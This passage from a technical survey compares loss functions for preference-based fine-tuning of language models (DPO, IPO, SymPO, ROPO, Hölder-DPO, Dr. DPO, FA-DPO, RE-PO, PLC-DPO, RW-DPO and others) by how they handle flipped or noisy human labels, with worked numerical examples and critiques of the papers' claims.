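The target margin is the difference between the two rewards, so a difference of 0.85 corresponds to a soft label of 70%. These differences are finite, and the developer can regularize the reward model to limit how closely it fits individual labels. The loss doesn't use labels directly, so it also works on unlabeled pairs. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the reward is the true one and the pairs cover all possible answers, minimizing the loss gives the same policy as reinforcement learning with the usual drift penalty.

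In the earlier example, accidents reversed the labels on 20 of 100 pairs. A reward model that learns from the 80 correct labels to prefer accuracy gives the accurate answer a higher reward on all 100 pairs, so the distillation targets favor the right answer even on the 20 mislabeled pairs. But a reward model that memorizes the 20 reversed labels passes those errors on, and one trained on labels from people who all like long answers treats length as quality.

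Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that uses a family of plausible reward models to guard against a bad one. It maximizes the policy's worst result across the family, where the result is the gain in reward over the reference model minus the drift penalty. The family must include a good approximation of people's real preferences. But if it is too varied, at least one member will penalize any given change, and the best policy stays close to the reference model.

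In practice, the loss takes the smallest distillation loss across the family and adds a penalty for making the reference model's usual answers unlikely. Taking the smallest loss fits a worst-case objective because, according to Fisch and colleagues, the worst-case solution is the optimal policy for one member of the family, the one closest to the reference model. This holds only if the family includes weighted averages of its members. For example, if the family contains only two reward models, and they score all answers in exactly opposite ways, the safest policy is the reference model itself, which is optimal for neither.

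In their summarization experiment, an "oracle" reward model relabeled all the pairs, and they selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For the family, they trained five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won at different rates. When at least half of the training pairs favored the shorter summary, distilling from this family beat DPO and IPO and was generally better than using a single reward model. The final policy often matched a reward model whose length bias was opposite to that of the training data. A family of checkpoints from one reward model's training gave no improvement.

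The successful family depended on the researchers knowing that length was the problem, so they could vary it deliberately. The experiment also had no labels that differed from the oracle's, only a skewed selection of pairs.

### IPO and near-certain preferences

IPO avoids infinite margins without a second model by giving all pairs the same finite target. Azar and colleagues trace the problem to DPO in effect maximizing the log-odds of a preference. On that scale, the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and no finite drift penalty can keep the margin finite. Azar and colleagues replace the log-odds with the preference probability, which cannot exceed 1.

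The resulting loss uses every label twice, once as "A beats B", with a value of 1, and once as "B beats A", with a value of 0. One copy pulls the margin toward 1 and the other toward 0, so the combined loss is, up to constants,

IPO loss = (m − 1/2)².

With the drift penalty at 0.1, this target allows the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's to reach about 150 times its reference value, compared with about a million times for cDPO at ε = 0.2.

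Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and IPO with two answers that the reference model gives equally often, the first of which everyone prefers. DPO's best policy always gives the first answer, however strong the penalty. IPO's best policy gives it 99% of the time at a penalty of 0.1, 62% at 1 and 51% at 10. Their simulations used only three or four possible answers, and they left tests on language models to future work.

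In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show that IPO amounts to giving every labeled winner a soft label of σ(1/2), or about 62%, and penalizing the squared error in log-odds. With one label per pair, IPO therefore shares cDPO's limitation of giving certain and doubtful pairs the same target. With several labels per pair, IPO does distinguish them, giving a target margin of 0.2 for a 7–3 vote and 0.5 for a 10–0 vote.

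IPO was designed to reduce overconfidence, and it doesn't identify flipped labels. Its gradient weight, 2 × (1/2 − m), is zero for a correctly labeled pair whose margin m has reached the target of 1/2. For a flipped pair, the weight is 2 at a margin of −0.5 and 7 at −3, while DPO's weight never exceeds 1. IPO protects against flipped labels mainly indirectly, because a model trained with it rarely reaches such extreme margins.

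Asadi and colleagues point out that the margin in all these losses fixes only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, relative to the reference model, so both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. They add a penalty that discourages the two probabilities from moving in the same direction. This keeps the probability of good answers from collapsing, but it does not help identify wrong labels.

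### Offsets

The term "target margin" also refers to an offset γ inside the DPO loss:

offset loss = −log σ(m − γ).

An offset delays the point at which the loss flattens out, but with one label per pair the margin still grows without limit, whereas IPO sets a target for it. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses the same offset for every pair and computes the margin from the average log-probability per token, without a reference model. DPO with an offset (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) uses a larger offset when one answer is much better than the other.

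Sun and colleagues use an example to show why the size of the reward gap might matter. A question about how to relieve work stress gets three answers: hiking (reward 0.9), stretching (0.8) and getting drunk (0.1). A rating-based offset would be small between hiking and stretching and large between hiking and getting drunk.

The gradient weight is σ(γ − m). Since the sigmoid always increases, any positive offset raises the weight of every pair, including flipped ones.

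| Margin m | Offset −1 | No offset (DPO) | Offset +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| +1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| +3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

When a pair's preference label is flipped, a positive offset strengthens the update in the wrong direction. Reducing the offset for doubtful pairs lessens this effect, but the update is weaker than DPO's only if the offset is negative.

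An offset can still help across many pairs, because it gives correct pairs more weight too. In the example with 100 pairs and a margin of 3 in favor of accuracy, an offset of 1 reduces the net push away from accuracy from 15.3 to 10.1. An offset exaggerates preferences and random flips shrink them, so the two can partly cancel, much as they do in rDPO. On a 7–3 split with no flips, an offset of 1 raises the settled margin from 0.85 to 1.43. With a flip rate of 0.2, the same offset gives 0.87, close to the correct 0.85. The close match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, and a developer would need to know the flip rate to reproduce it.

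Rating-based offsets are riskier when the label and the ratings come from the same judge. A judge who wrongly rates a long answer 9 and a better short one 3 produces both a flipped label and a large offset favoring the long answer. Ratings from a different judge can at least reveal a conflict with the label.

### Dynamic target margins in γ-PO

γ-PO, the method of Sun and colleagues, adjusts the offsets during training. It assumes that pairs with large margins are reliable and pairs with small margins are ambiguous. Each training step works as follows:

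1. The method computes the current margin m of every pair in the batch, using either DPO's or SimPO's definition.
2. It adds recent margins from a queue, because a single batch is too small to show how margins are distributed.
3. It distributes offsets across these pairs. Their average stays at a baseline γ₀, and the method chooses them to minimize the average of −log σ(m − γ) plus τ times a penalty for uneven offsets.
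4. It updates the language model on −log σ(m − γ) with each pair's own offset.

Raising an offset increases the loss most on pairs with low margins, so the third step shifts offset from them to pairs with high margins. The penalty limits this shift. With only two pairs, margins of 3 and −3, and γ₀ and τ both equal to 1, the offsets are about 1.38 and 0.62. If the second pair has a flipped label, its gradient weight is 0.974, compared with 0.982 under a fixed offset of 1 and 0.953 under plain DPO.

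Shrinking the offset therefore removes only part of the extra weight that the offset had added. Because γ-PO's offsets never fall below zero, a flipped pair always gets at least as much weight as it would at the same margin with no offset.

The offsets may also vary little in practice. Setting the slopes in the third step equal across pairs shows that the largest offset is at most e^(γ₀/τ) times the smallest. For Llama 3, Sun and colleagues list γ₀ = 0.4 and τ = 10, which makes this limit 1.04. SimPO's code expresses the offset as a fraction of β. If the 0.4 is also a fraction of β, the real γ₀ is 4 and the limit is 1.49. Even then, a doubtful pair's offset is at least two thirds of the average.

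Sun and colleagues describe γ-PO as label smoothing that adapts to each pair, with more smoothing where the margin is small. Their formula does not support this for pairs that the model ranks the same way as the label. For example, with γ₀ = 1, a margin of 0.5 and an offset 0.1 below the baseline, the formula gives a smoothing value of about −0.09, which would sharpen the label. The formula also equates the values of two losses at one margin, but training depends on their slopes.

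A deeper problem is that γ-PO estimates the degree of preference from the model being trained. A low margin can mean that the label is flipped, that the answers are nearly tied, or that the label is correct but the model hasn't learned it yet. In the DPO version, all margins start at zero, so at first the method can't tell pairs apart. If most labels favor long answers, the model learns that preference, and correct labels that favor short answers lose part of their offset.

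## Theory: bounded and worst-case losses that need no flip rate

cDPO and rDPO need a flip rate, and soft labels need a trustworthy degree of preference for every pair. Developers often have neither. Some losses avoid both requirements by limiting how hard a single pair can push the model, so that a label the model strongly contradicts has little effect. Others come from distributionally robust optimization, which trains on reweighted versions of the dataset in case the observed one is misleading.

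### Symmetric losses

A loss ℓ is symmetric if its value on a pair and its value on the same pair with the label reversed always add up to the same constant:

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K for every margin m.

Suppose random flips reverse each label with probability ε, and let m be the margin in favor of the labeler's real choice. The average loss on noisy labels is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε[K − ℓ(m)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

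When ε is below one half, the expected symmetric loss on noisy labels is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant. Neither change affects which model has the lowest average loss, so the same model is best on noisy and clean labels, and the developer doesn't need to know ε. Applying rDPO's correction to a symmetric loss would only rescale it and shift it by a constant.

The logistic loss that DPO uses fails the test because L(m) + L(−m) changes with the margin, from 1.39 at a margin of 0 to 3.10 at 3 and 10.00 at 10.

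Nishimori and colleagues put the DPO margin into a symmetric loss and call the method SymPO. They consider three such losses:

- The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), falls smoothly from 1 to 0.
- The ramp loss, max(0, min(1, (1 − m)/2)), is a straight line between margins of −1 and 1 and flat outside them.
- The unhinged loss, 1 − m, is a straight line with no end. It is symmetric but not bounded, and its margins never stop growing.

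The gradient weight of the sigmoid loss is σ(m)σ(−m), which is the same at m and −m. In the earlier example of 100 pairs with 20 flipped labels, DPO has a net push of 15.3 away from accuracy. The sigmoid loss has a net push of 2.7 toward it, which is 60% of the 4.5 it would have with clean labels.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data covering every pair of answers, minimizing a standard symmetric loss ranks the answers in the order of their true rewards. A policy with the right ranking earns a higher average reward than the reference model. This guarantee is modest, because such a policy may still fall short of the best one. They also acknowledge that the proof does not fully extend to finite datasets.

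The guarantee covers the order of the answers but not the size of the reward gaps. On a 7–3 split, the average sigmoid loss is 0.7σ(−m) + 0.3σ(m) = 0.7 − 0.4σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin m grows. A 7–3 split therefore drives the margin toward infinity, just as a unanimous vote does, while DPO stops at a margin of 0.85 on the split. No loss could recover the gap from the labels alone, because the labels don't show whether a split comes from real differences in taste or from flipped labels.

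### Reducing two flip rates to one

The proof above assumes a single flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues extend it to position-dependent errors through the reduction to one average rate mentioned earlier. Their lemma requires the model's score to change sign when the two answers trade places, which the margin always does. The argument has two steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for each pair. On heads, swap the answers and reverse both the true label and the recorded one. The two sign changes cancel, so the loss stays the same.
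2. After the swaps, the better answer comes first half the time, and the error rate is the same in both positions. It equals πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂, where π is the original share of pairs with the better answer first, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates when the better answer comes first and second.

If the better answer comes first in 80% of pairs, the hurried annotator's error rates of 5% and 30% average to a single rate of 10%.

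The coin toss equalizes the rates over the whole dataset but not for each pair. Suppose the developer always shows model X's answer first, so the annotator mislabels 5% of the pairs that X should win and 30% of those it should lose. By the formula for the noisy loss, X's wins count with a factor of 0.9 and its losses with a factor of 0.4. Now suppose a change to the trained model raises the loss by 0.10 on X's wins and lowers it by 0.15 on equally many of X's losses. The change lowers the total loss on clean labels but raises it on noisy ones, because 0.9 × 0.10 exceeds 0.4 × 0.15.

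A model flexible enough to fit both groups avoids this trade-off. Otherwise, the developer should randomize the order of the answers before labeling, although this removes the problem only for position errors. Nishimori and colleagues leave content-dependent flips to future work, and note that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar answers than distinct ones.

### ROPO: a mixed loss with filtering

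A year before SymPO, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combined the sigmoid loss with the DPO loss:

ROPO loss = [4α/(1 + α)²] × [L(m) + ασ(−m)].

The constant α is at least 1, and their main experiments use 14. The gradient weight is

weight = [4α/(1 + α)²] × σ(−m) × [1 + ασ(m)].

At α = 14, the weight peaks at 1 near a margin of −0.14 and falls as the model contradicts the label more strongly. It levels off at 0.25 instead of zero because of the DPO term. Liang and colleagues keep that term because it produces softer preferences, which they think could protect minority views, and because DPO's aggressive weighting may be useful on clean data.

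The proof of noise tolerance covers only the sigmoid term, under random flips. On a 7–3 split, where the correct margin is 0.85, the full mixture loss has its minimum at a margin of 3.0, and a flip rate of 0.2 moves that minimum to 2.3.

ROPO also removes suspicious pairs. Liang and colleagues give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, fix the sum of the weights, and minimize the weighted loss over both the weights and the model. For a given model, the best weights are 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest. Training alternates between updating the model and dropping the pairs with the highest losses (by default, the top 20%). Neither step can raise the objective, so its value converges. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that this is convergence of the algorithm, not statistical consistency. It does not show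 that the dropped pairs are the flipped ones.

Liang and colleagues argue that the sigmoid loss separates flipped pairs from correct ones more easily than the DPO loss does. For example, with a flip rate of 0.3 and two pairs on which 60% of people prefer the better answer, their theorem guarantees that a correct label has a lower DPO loss than a flipped one only when the model is within 4 percentage points of the DPO optimum. For the sigmoid loss, the model only has to be within 50 points.

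The comparison makes the sigmoid loss look better than it is, because the loss's optimum gives the better answer a probability of 1. Being within 50 percentage points of that probability means only that the model already picks the right winner on both pairs, in which case the DPO loss separates the pairs too. Both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so they rank the pairs identically for any one model.

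Any advantage has to come from how the loss trained the model, and Liang and colleagues have evidence of such an advantage. In a summarization test with Llama-2-7B, flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest loss after training with ROPO, compared with about 34% after training with DPO.

Dropping pairs can also remove useful prompts. For each dropped pair, ROPO samples new answers from the model and pairs them with the two original answers, labeling the originals as preferred. It then adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss. These labels are guesses that become less reliable as the model improves.

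### Hölder-DPO: influence that returns to zero

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, measure robustness with the influence function from classical statistics, which describes how fast the trained parameters move when a tiny share of flipped pairs enters a clean dataset. For an ordinary average loss, the influence of a flipped pair is proportional to that pair's gradient. A loss is "redescending" if this influence returns to zero as the flipped pair's margin goes to minus infinity. DPO is not redescending, because its gradient weight goes to 1 in that limit.

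Minimizing the DPO loss amounts to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the labels and the model's predictions. This divergence uses logarithms, which have no lower limit as a probability approaches zero. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with a divergence from the Hölder family that uses powers of the probability. In practice, the loss on one pair is

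Hölder-DPO loss = −(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1 + γ),

with γ = 2 by default. Differentiating gives

weight = γ(1 + γ) × σ(m)^γ × σ(−m)².

The factor σ(m)^γ makes the weight vanish on extreme flips. Fujisawa and colleagues prove this redescending property assuming that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly. The influence function describes only very light contamination, so to cover heavier contamination they also assume that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability. This is reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but when annotators split 7–3, a correct model gives the reversed label a probability of 30%.

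A stronger result holds for random flips when γ = 2, the default in Hölder-DPO. The weight is then 6[σ(m)σ(−m)]², which is the same at m and −m, and the losses at m and −m add up to −1 for every m. This makes the loss symmetric, so the short proof for symmetric losses applies at any flip rate below one half. Like the other symmetric losses, it also drives the margin on a 7–3 split to infinity. Other values of γ break the symmetry.

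Fujisawa and colleagues say that no existing alignment method is redescending. Their analysis leaves out the plain sigmoid loss, whose weight also vanishes at extreme margins. The weight of the exact likelihood with a known flip rate vanishes there too.

Hölder-DPO also produces an estimate of the flip rate from the trained model's probabilities for the recorded labels:

estimated ε = 1 − mean[σ(m)] × mean[σ(m)^γ] / mean[σ(m)^(1 + γ)].

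If the model gives 80% of the labels a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0, all three means are 0.8 and the estimate is 20%. The method then flags the 20% of pairs whose labels are least probable. But if people's tastes split seven to three on every pair and the model is certain of each majority choice, the estimate is 30% even though nobody made a mistake. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the majority's opinion as the target and minority opinions as noise, and they consider this inappropriate for matters such as opinion formation.

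The estimate also depends on γ. In a test with 40% random flips, it was 24% at γ = 2 and 44% at γ = 8. A developer who wants an accurate estimate therefore has to choose γ well instead of choosing ε.

### Dr. DPO and the direction of hedging

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) normally prepares a model for the worst dataset that resembles the observed one. Give each pair a weight q, with the weights averaging 1. For a given model, the worst weights maximize the weighted loss minus a penalty for straying from equal weights. With the KL divergence as the penalty and a constant β′ as its strength, the quantity to maximize is

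mean[qL] − β′ × mean[q log q].

Setting the derivative to zero makes q proportional to e^(L/β′). Substituting this back gives

worst-case loss = β′ log mean[e^(L/β′)].

Worst-case losses give the most weight to high-loss pairs. This helps if those pairs are correct examples from a group of users that the dataset underrepresents, but if they are flips, it amplifies their effect.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, describe their method, Dr. DPO, as optimizing against worst-case pairs. Their formula does the opposite, because it maximizes the weighted log-likelihood, −L, where standard DRO maximizes the weighted loss. Replacing L with −L in the derivation and changing the sign of the result to obtain a loss gives

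Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log mean[e^(−L/β′)] = −β′ log mean[σ(m)^(1/β′)].

The weights are now proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′), so high-loss pairs count less. Dr. DPO uses the most favorable reweighting of the data, which is the right direction if the high-loss pairs have flipped labels.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a correct pair with a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair with a loss of 1.0. Dr. DPO weights them at about 2 and 0 when β′ = 0.1, and at 1.42 and 0.58 when β′ = 1, the default. Worst-case DRO would reverse the default weights. A very large β′ makes all weights equal, which turns Dr. DPO back into DPO. In the example with 100 pairs and a margin of 3, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 pushes toward accuracy with a total of 3.5. Worst-case DRO pushes away from accuracy with a total of 78.7, about five times as hard as DPO does.

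At its default setting, β′ = 1, Dr. DPO is closely related to SymPO. Its loss is −log mean[σ(m)], and minimizing this is the same as minimizing the average sigmoid loss, mean[σ(−m)]. On any batch, the gradients of these two losses point in the same direction and differ only in size. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 therefore keeps its minimizer under random flips but does not preserve the size of the reward gaps. At β′ = 2, the margin on a 7–3 split settles at 1.69, twice the correct value of 0.85, and larger values of β′ bring it closer to the correct value.

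The guarantee that Wu and colleagues state is harder to accept. Their theorem puts an upper bound on the average loss under any reweighting within a given KL distance of the data. The bound is the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. But equal weights, which give the ordinary average loss, are always within that distance, and by Jensen's inequality this average is at least as large as the Dr. DPO loss. In the two-pair illustration, the average is 0.55 and the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 0.1 is 0.17, so a large dataset made of copies of those pairs would violate the bound. A bound does hold for the favorable reweighting that the loss selects.

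Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses that are not redescending. This classification also conflicts with Dr. DPO's formula, in which a pair's total gradient weight is proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′) × σ(−m) and therefore goes to zero on extreme flips.

Wu and colleagues also relate DRO to β, the constant in the margin that limits drift from the reference model. They find that β should be smaller when the reference model was trained on low-quality text, so that the new model can move further from it. Lowering β did not undo the damage from flipped labels, so they added β′.

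### The cost on clean data

Bounded losses have the same weakness as the exact likelihood. They suppress both flipped labels and correct labels that the model has not yet learned. Suppose most prompts in a dataset call for detailed answers and a few call for a single word. Once the model has learned to prefer detail, the correct labels on those few prompts have negative margins, as flipped labels would. If most annotators wrongly favor long answers, the accurate labels are the minority, and the loss suppresses the labels that could correct the bias.

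The table shows each loss's gradient weight relative to its weight at a margin of zero, where training starts. ROPO uses α = 14, Hölder-DPO uses γ = 2, and worst-case DRO uses β′ = 1. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 matches the sigmoid column, apart from a factor common to the whole batch.

| Margin m | DPO | Sigmoid | ROPO | Hölder-DPO | Worst-case DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.91 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 20.1 |
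| −1 | 1.46 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| +3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

If small gradient steps change a correct pair's margin in proportion to these weights, moving the margin from −3 to 0 takes 2.3 times as long with ROPO's loss as with DPO, 3.3 times as long with the sigmoid loss and 9.5 times as long with Hölder-DPO. ROPO's filter also drops a fifth of the pairs by default, even if every label is correct.

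Experiments give only indirect evidence of this drawback because public preference datasets already contain errors. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests without added flips, ROPO's loss alone scored 89.2% against DPO's 90.6%, though they took the DPO figure from a published model. Nishimori and colleagues, also without added flips, found that the sigmoid loss did slightly better than DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues removed the pairs that Hölder-DPO had flagged and trained plain DPO on the rest, and it did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. They attribute this to simpler losses learning more effectively on clean data, but the two models also trained on different data.

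## Theory: losses that estimate which labels are flipped

Some losses estimate during training whether each pair's label is wrong, and then keep the label, reduce its weight or reverse it. Most of them start from the exact likelihood for random flips and replace the single flip rate ε with a separate value for each pair. Bounded losses give little weight to any pair whose label strongly disagrees with the model, without estimating whether the label is wrong.

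If each pair has one label and its own unconstrained ε, the likelihood is highest when every label the model contradicts counts as a flip, so any model could fit any dataset. FA-DPO constrains ε by predicting it from a few features of the pair, and RE-PO does so by giving all labels from one annotator the same reliability. PLC-DPO uses a fixed formula instead, and RW-DPO adds a penalty for each label it treats as unreliable.

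### Flip rates predicted from the content

*When Human Preferences Flip* introduces Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which models labeling in two stages. The annotator first forms a preference that follows the Bradley-Terry model. Then something external, such as a distraction, reverses the label with a probability ε that depends on the pair. The loss is the exact likelihood with this varying ε.

A logistic regression predicts ε from six features, two of each kind:

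- The average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between their lengths. Long answers are tiring to compare.
- The average log-probability of the two answers under the model in training, and the absolute difference. This measures perplexity, and text that a model finds improbable is often hard for people to follow.
- The average of the two rewards implied by the DPO formula, and the absolute difference, which is the size of the margin without its sign.

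The gradient weight is also that of the exact likelihood, calculated with each pair's own predicted flip rate ε. At a margin of −3, where DPO's weight is 0.95, it is 0.44 for ε = 0.05, 0.12 for ε = 0.2 and 0.02 for ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, so the label counts as evidence for the other answer. At a margin of zero, for example, the weight is −0.30 for ε = 0.8 and 0.30 for ε = 0.2.

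Training begins with ordinary DPO. It then alternates between several steps on the regression, with the language model fixed, and several steps on the language model, with the regression fixed. The paper proves that if the flip probabilities are right, the loss has the same minimum as DPO on clean labels. It also proves that if the language model's preference probabilities are right, gradient descent on the regression converges quickly to the correct parameters. Each model's guarantee therefore depends on the other model already being accurate, and neither is at the start of training. The second proof also requires the true preference probabilities to be bounded away from 50%, because a label on an evenly matched pair gives no information about how often labels flip.

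FA-DPO's features have a more basic limitation: none of them changes when the two answers are swapped. The paper designs them this way because the order of the answers in a pair is arbitrary. If one answer has 100 words and the other has 400, the regression receives an average length of 250 and a difference of 300, whichever one was labeled better. It can learn that annotators often make mistakes on such pairs, but not that the mistakes favor the longer answer.

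Suppose annotators judge 100 such pairs, and the longer answer is better in half of them. They label those 50 correctly, but in the other 50 they wrongly choose the longer answer 20 times, so 70 labels favor the longer answer. If the model can tell the answers apart only by their length, DPO learns that longer answers win 70% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. FA-DPO with the correct average flip rate of 0.2 solves 0.7 = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which gives p = 0.83. Any flip rate between 0 and 0.3 moves the estimate further from the truth, because the formula assumes that flips pulled the share of labels toward 50%, when in this example they raised it from 50% to 70%.

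A feature that recorded whether the labeled winner was the longer answer would let the regression represent this bias. But the regression still could not establish that the labels are biased, because the same 70 labels could also come from annotators who make no mistakes, if longer answers really are better 70% of the time.

### One reliability per annotator

*RE-PO* (2025) attaches the uncertainty to people instead of content. Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that a label from that annotator matches the true preference. Neither the reliabilities nor the true preferences are visible, so the method uses expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between guessing the hidden quantities and fitting the model to the guesses:

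1. With the model and the reliabilities fixed, Bayes' rule gives the probability w that each label is correct: w = ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)].
2. With w fixed, the language model trains on wL(m) + (1 − w)L(−m), and each annotator's new reliability is the average of w over that annotator's labels.

The loss in the second step is the soft-label loss with target w. Its gradient weight, w − σ(m), equals that of the exact likelihood at ε = 1 − η. For a single annotator, RE-PO therefore fits the exact likelihood and also estimates the flip rate.

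This correction depends heavily on the other pairs in the dataset. The log-odds of w equal the margin plus log(η/(1 − η)), and the second term is 1.39 at η = 0.8. If the model can fit one pair without affecting the rest, each full round raises that pair's margin by 1.39, from −3 to −1.61, then to −0.23 and then to 1.16. After three rounds, the model's ranking of the pair has reversed to match the label. Only contrary evidence from similar pairs can keep the margin from rising this way.

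The same procedure works with IPO, SimPO and CPO (another DPO variant), once each loss has a matching probability model. *RE-PO* includes a proof that the method recovers the annotators' true reliabilities if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning it already predicts the true preferences, and each update uses the full data.

### Clean, flipped or tied

FA-DPO and RE-PO assume that every label is either right or wrong, which leaves no place for forced ties. PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, adds a third state. Each training step works as follows:

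1. Compute the margin m of every pair in the batch.
2. Standardize it by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. The result, z, is needed because the scale of the margins changes during training.
3. Give the pair three scores: z/τ₁ for clean, −z/τ₁ for flipped and −|z|/τ₂ for tied, each plus a constant that sets a starting preference for that state. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
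4. Mix three losses with these weights: L(m) for clean, L(−m) for flipped and log(1 + e^|m|) for tied. The last is lowest at a margin of zero.
5. Blend the mixture with the plain DPO loss. The mixture's share is γC, where C measures how strongly one state dominates.

The confidence gate is C = [ (largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3) ]^κ, which is 0 when all three weights are equal and 1 when one state has all the weight. The factor γ is zero during warm-up, so training starts as ordinary DPO. In the default recipe, warm-up takes the first 7% of training, and γ then rises to at most 0.85.

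Cho and colleagues describe the weights as scores for choosing a training action and warn against treating them as calibrated probabilities. The tie state can still push the model toward the given label. Its loss is always the larger of L(m) and L(−m), so when the model contradicts a pair's label, the loss is identical to plain DPO until the margin reaches zero.

### A penalty for distrust

RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, estimates a weight w between 0 and 1 for each pair. It models the probability of the recorded label as

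wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

At w = 1 this is the DPO model. At w = 1/2 the probability is one half for any margin, so the pair has no influence, and at w = 0 the label counts as reversed. The weight is the same quantity as 1 − ε in FA-DPO, but no features predict it. A penalty on u = −log w keeps most weights at 1 instead:

penalty = λu − u²/(2a) while u is below aλ, and aλ²/2 from there on.

The penalty rises with slope λ as soon as the weight leaves 1, so changing a label's weight over a mild contradiction increases the penalty by more than it reduces the rest of the loss. The penalty then flattens out, so a label can be completely reversed with a finite penalty.

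To find the weights, RW-DPO divides each margin by a robust standard deviation based on the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme pairs can't distort. It doesn't subtract the mean, so a negative z always means that the model disagrees with the label. The agreement t = tanh(z/2) lies between −1 and 1. If t is zero or positive, the new weight is 1. If t is negative,

new w = min{ 1, s(1 − t) / [2|t|(1 + s)] }, where s = max(0, λ + (log old w)/a).

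All weights start at 1. The first update lowers a weight only if z is below −c. The developer chooses c, which sets λ = e^c − 1. A lower weight reduces s, which lets the next update lower the weight further. Once w falls to a saturation value of e^(−aλ), s is zero and the label is reversed. With c = 1 and a saturation value of 0.3, the weight of a pair held at z = −3 falls to 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37, 0.24 and then 0.

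Between updates, the language model trains on the weighted likelihood, using the original margins. RW-DPO starts from a complete DPO fit instead of a short warm-up.

Luo and colleagues did not reverse any labels when they trained a language model. They set c to 0.85 and the saturation value to 0.005, which keeps every weight at or above one half. They explain that flips are harder to identify from a language model's margins than from those in their simulations, so weakening a suspicious label is safer than reversing it.

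R3M, an earlier method by Bukharin and colleagues (2024), uses a simpler penalty. It adds a correction δ to each pair's margin and a penalty λδ to the loss, so the loss on a pair is L(m + δ) + λδ. For a fixed model, the best correction is zero until DPO's gradient weight reaches λ. Beyond that point, the correction keeps the weight at λ. With λ = 0.7, a pair at a margin of −3 gets a correction of 2.15 and a weight of 0.70 instead of 0.95. R3M therefore limits the influence of a flipped label but never removes it. Luo and colleagues chose a penalty that flattens because one with a constant slope keeps shrinking large corrections, which biases the estimates.

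### One contradicted pair in PLC-DPO and RW-DPO

For example, a pair might have a margin of −3 in a dataset where both the ordinary and the robust measures give an average margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

PLC-DPO standardizes the margin to z = (−3 − 1)/2 = −2. The default recipe has τ₁ = 0.55, τ₂ = 1.15 and κ = 0.8. Cho and colleagues don't list the starting preferences, so we assume they are equal. The scores are 3.64 for flipped, −1.74 for tied and −3.64 for clean, and the weights are 0.995, 0.005 and 0.001. The gate is 0.99, and late in training the mixture's share of the loss is 0.84. Overall, the reversed label gets 84% of the loss and the recorded label gets 16%, equivalent to a soft label of 0.16. The model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05, so the gradient weight is 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11.

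RW-DPO doesn't subtract the mean, so z = −3/2 = −1.5 and t = −0.64. With the language-model settings, the first update gives w = 0.74, and if the margin stays the same, w settles at 0.72. The gradient weight is 0.06.

At this margin, both methods still push slightly toward the recorded label, even though PLC-DPO is almost certain that it is flipped, because the model's confidence exceeds the corrected target. The result changes with β. Both groups of researchers trained with β = 0.01, a tenth of the usual default, which makes the same model's margins ten times smaller. Standardizing cancels this change, so the state weights stay the same, but the losses use the unstandardized margins.

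| Loss | Gradient weight at margin −3 | Gradient weight at margin −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| RW-DPO | 0.06 | 0.23 |

At the smaller β, PLC-DPO trains against the recorded label, and RW-DPO only reduces its influence.

Subtracting the mean can also lead PLC-DPO to reverse labels to which the model assigns a probability above 50%. Suppose the average margin has risen to 3, with a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 1 again has z = −2, so PLC-DPO treats it as flipped, although the model gives its label a probability of 73%. The gradient weight is −0.58, compared with 0.27 under DPO. With equal starting preferences, PLC-DPO scores "flipped" above "clean" for every pair below the running mean, even if every label in the dataset is correct.

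### Weights learned from a second objective

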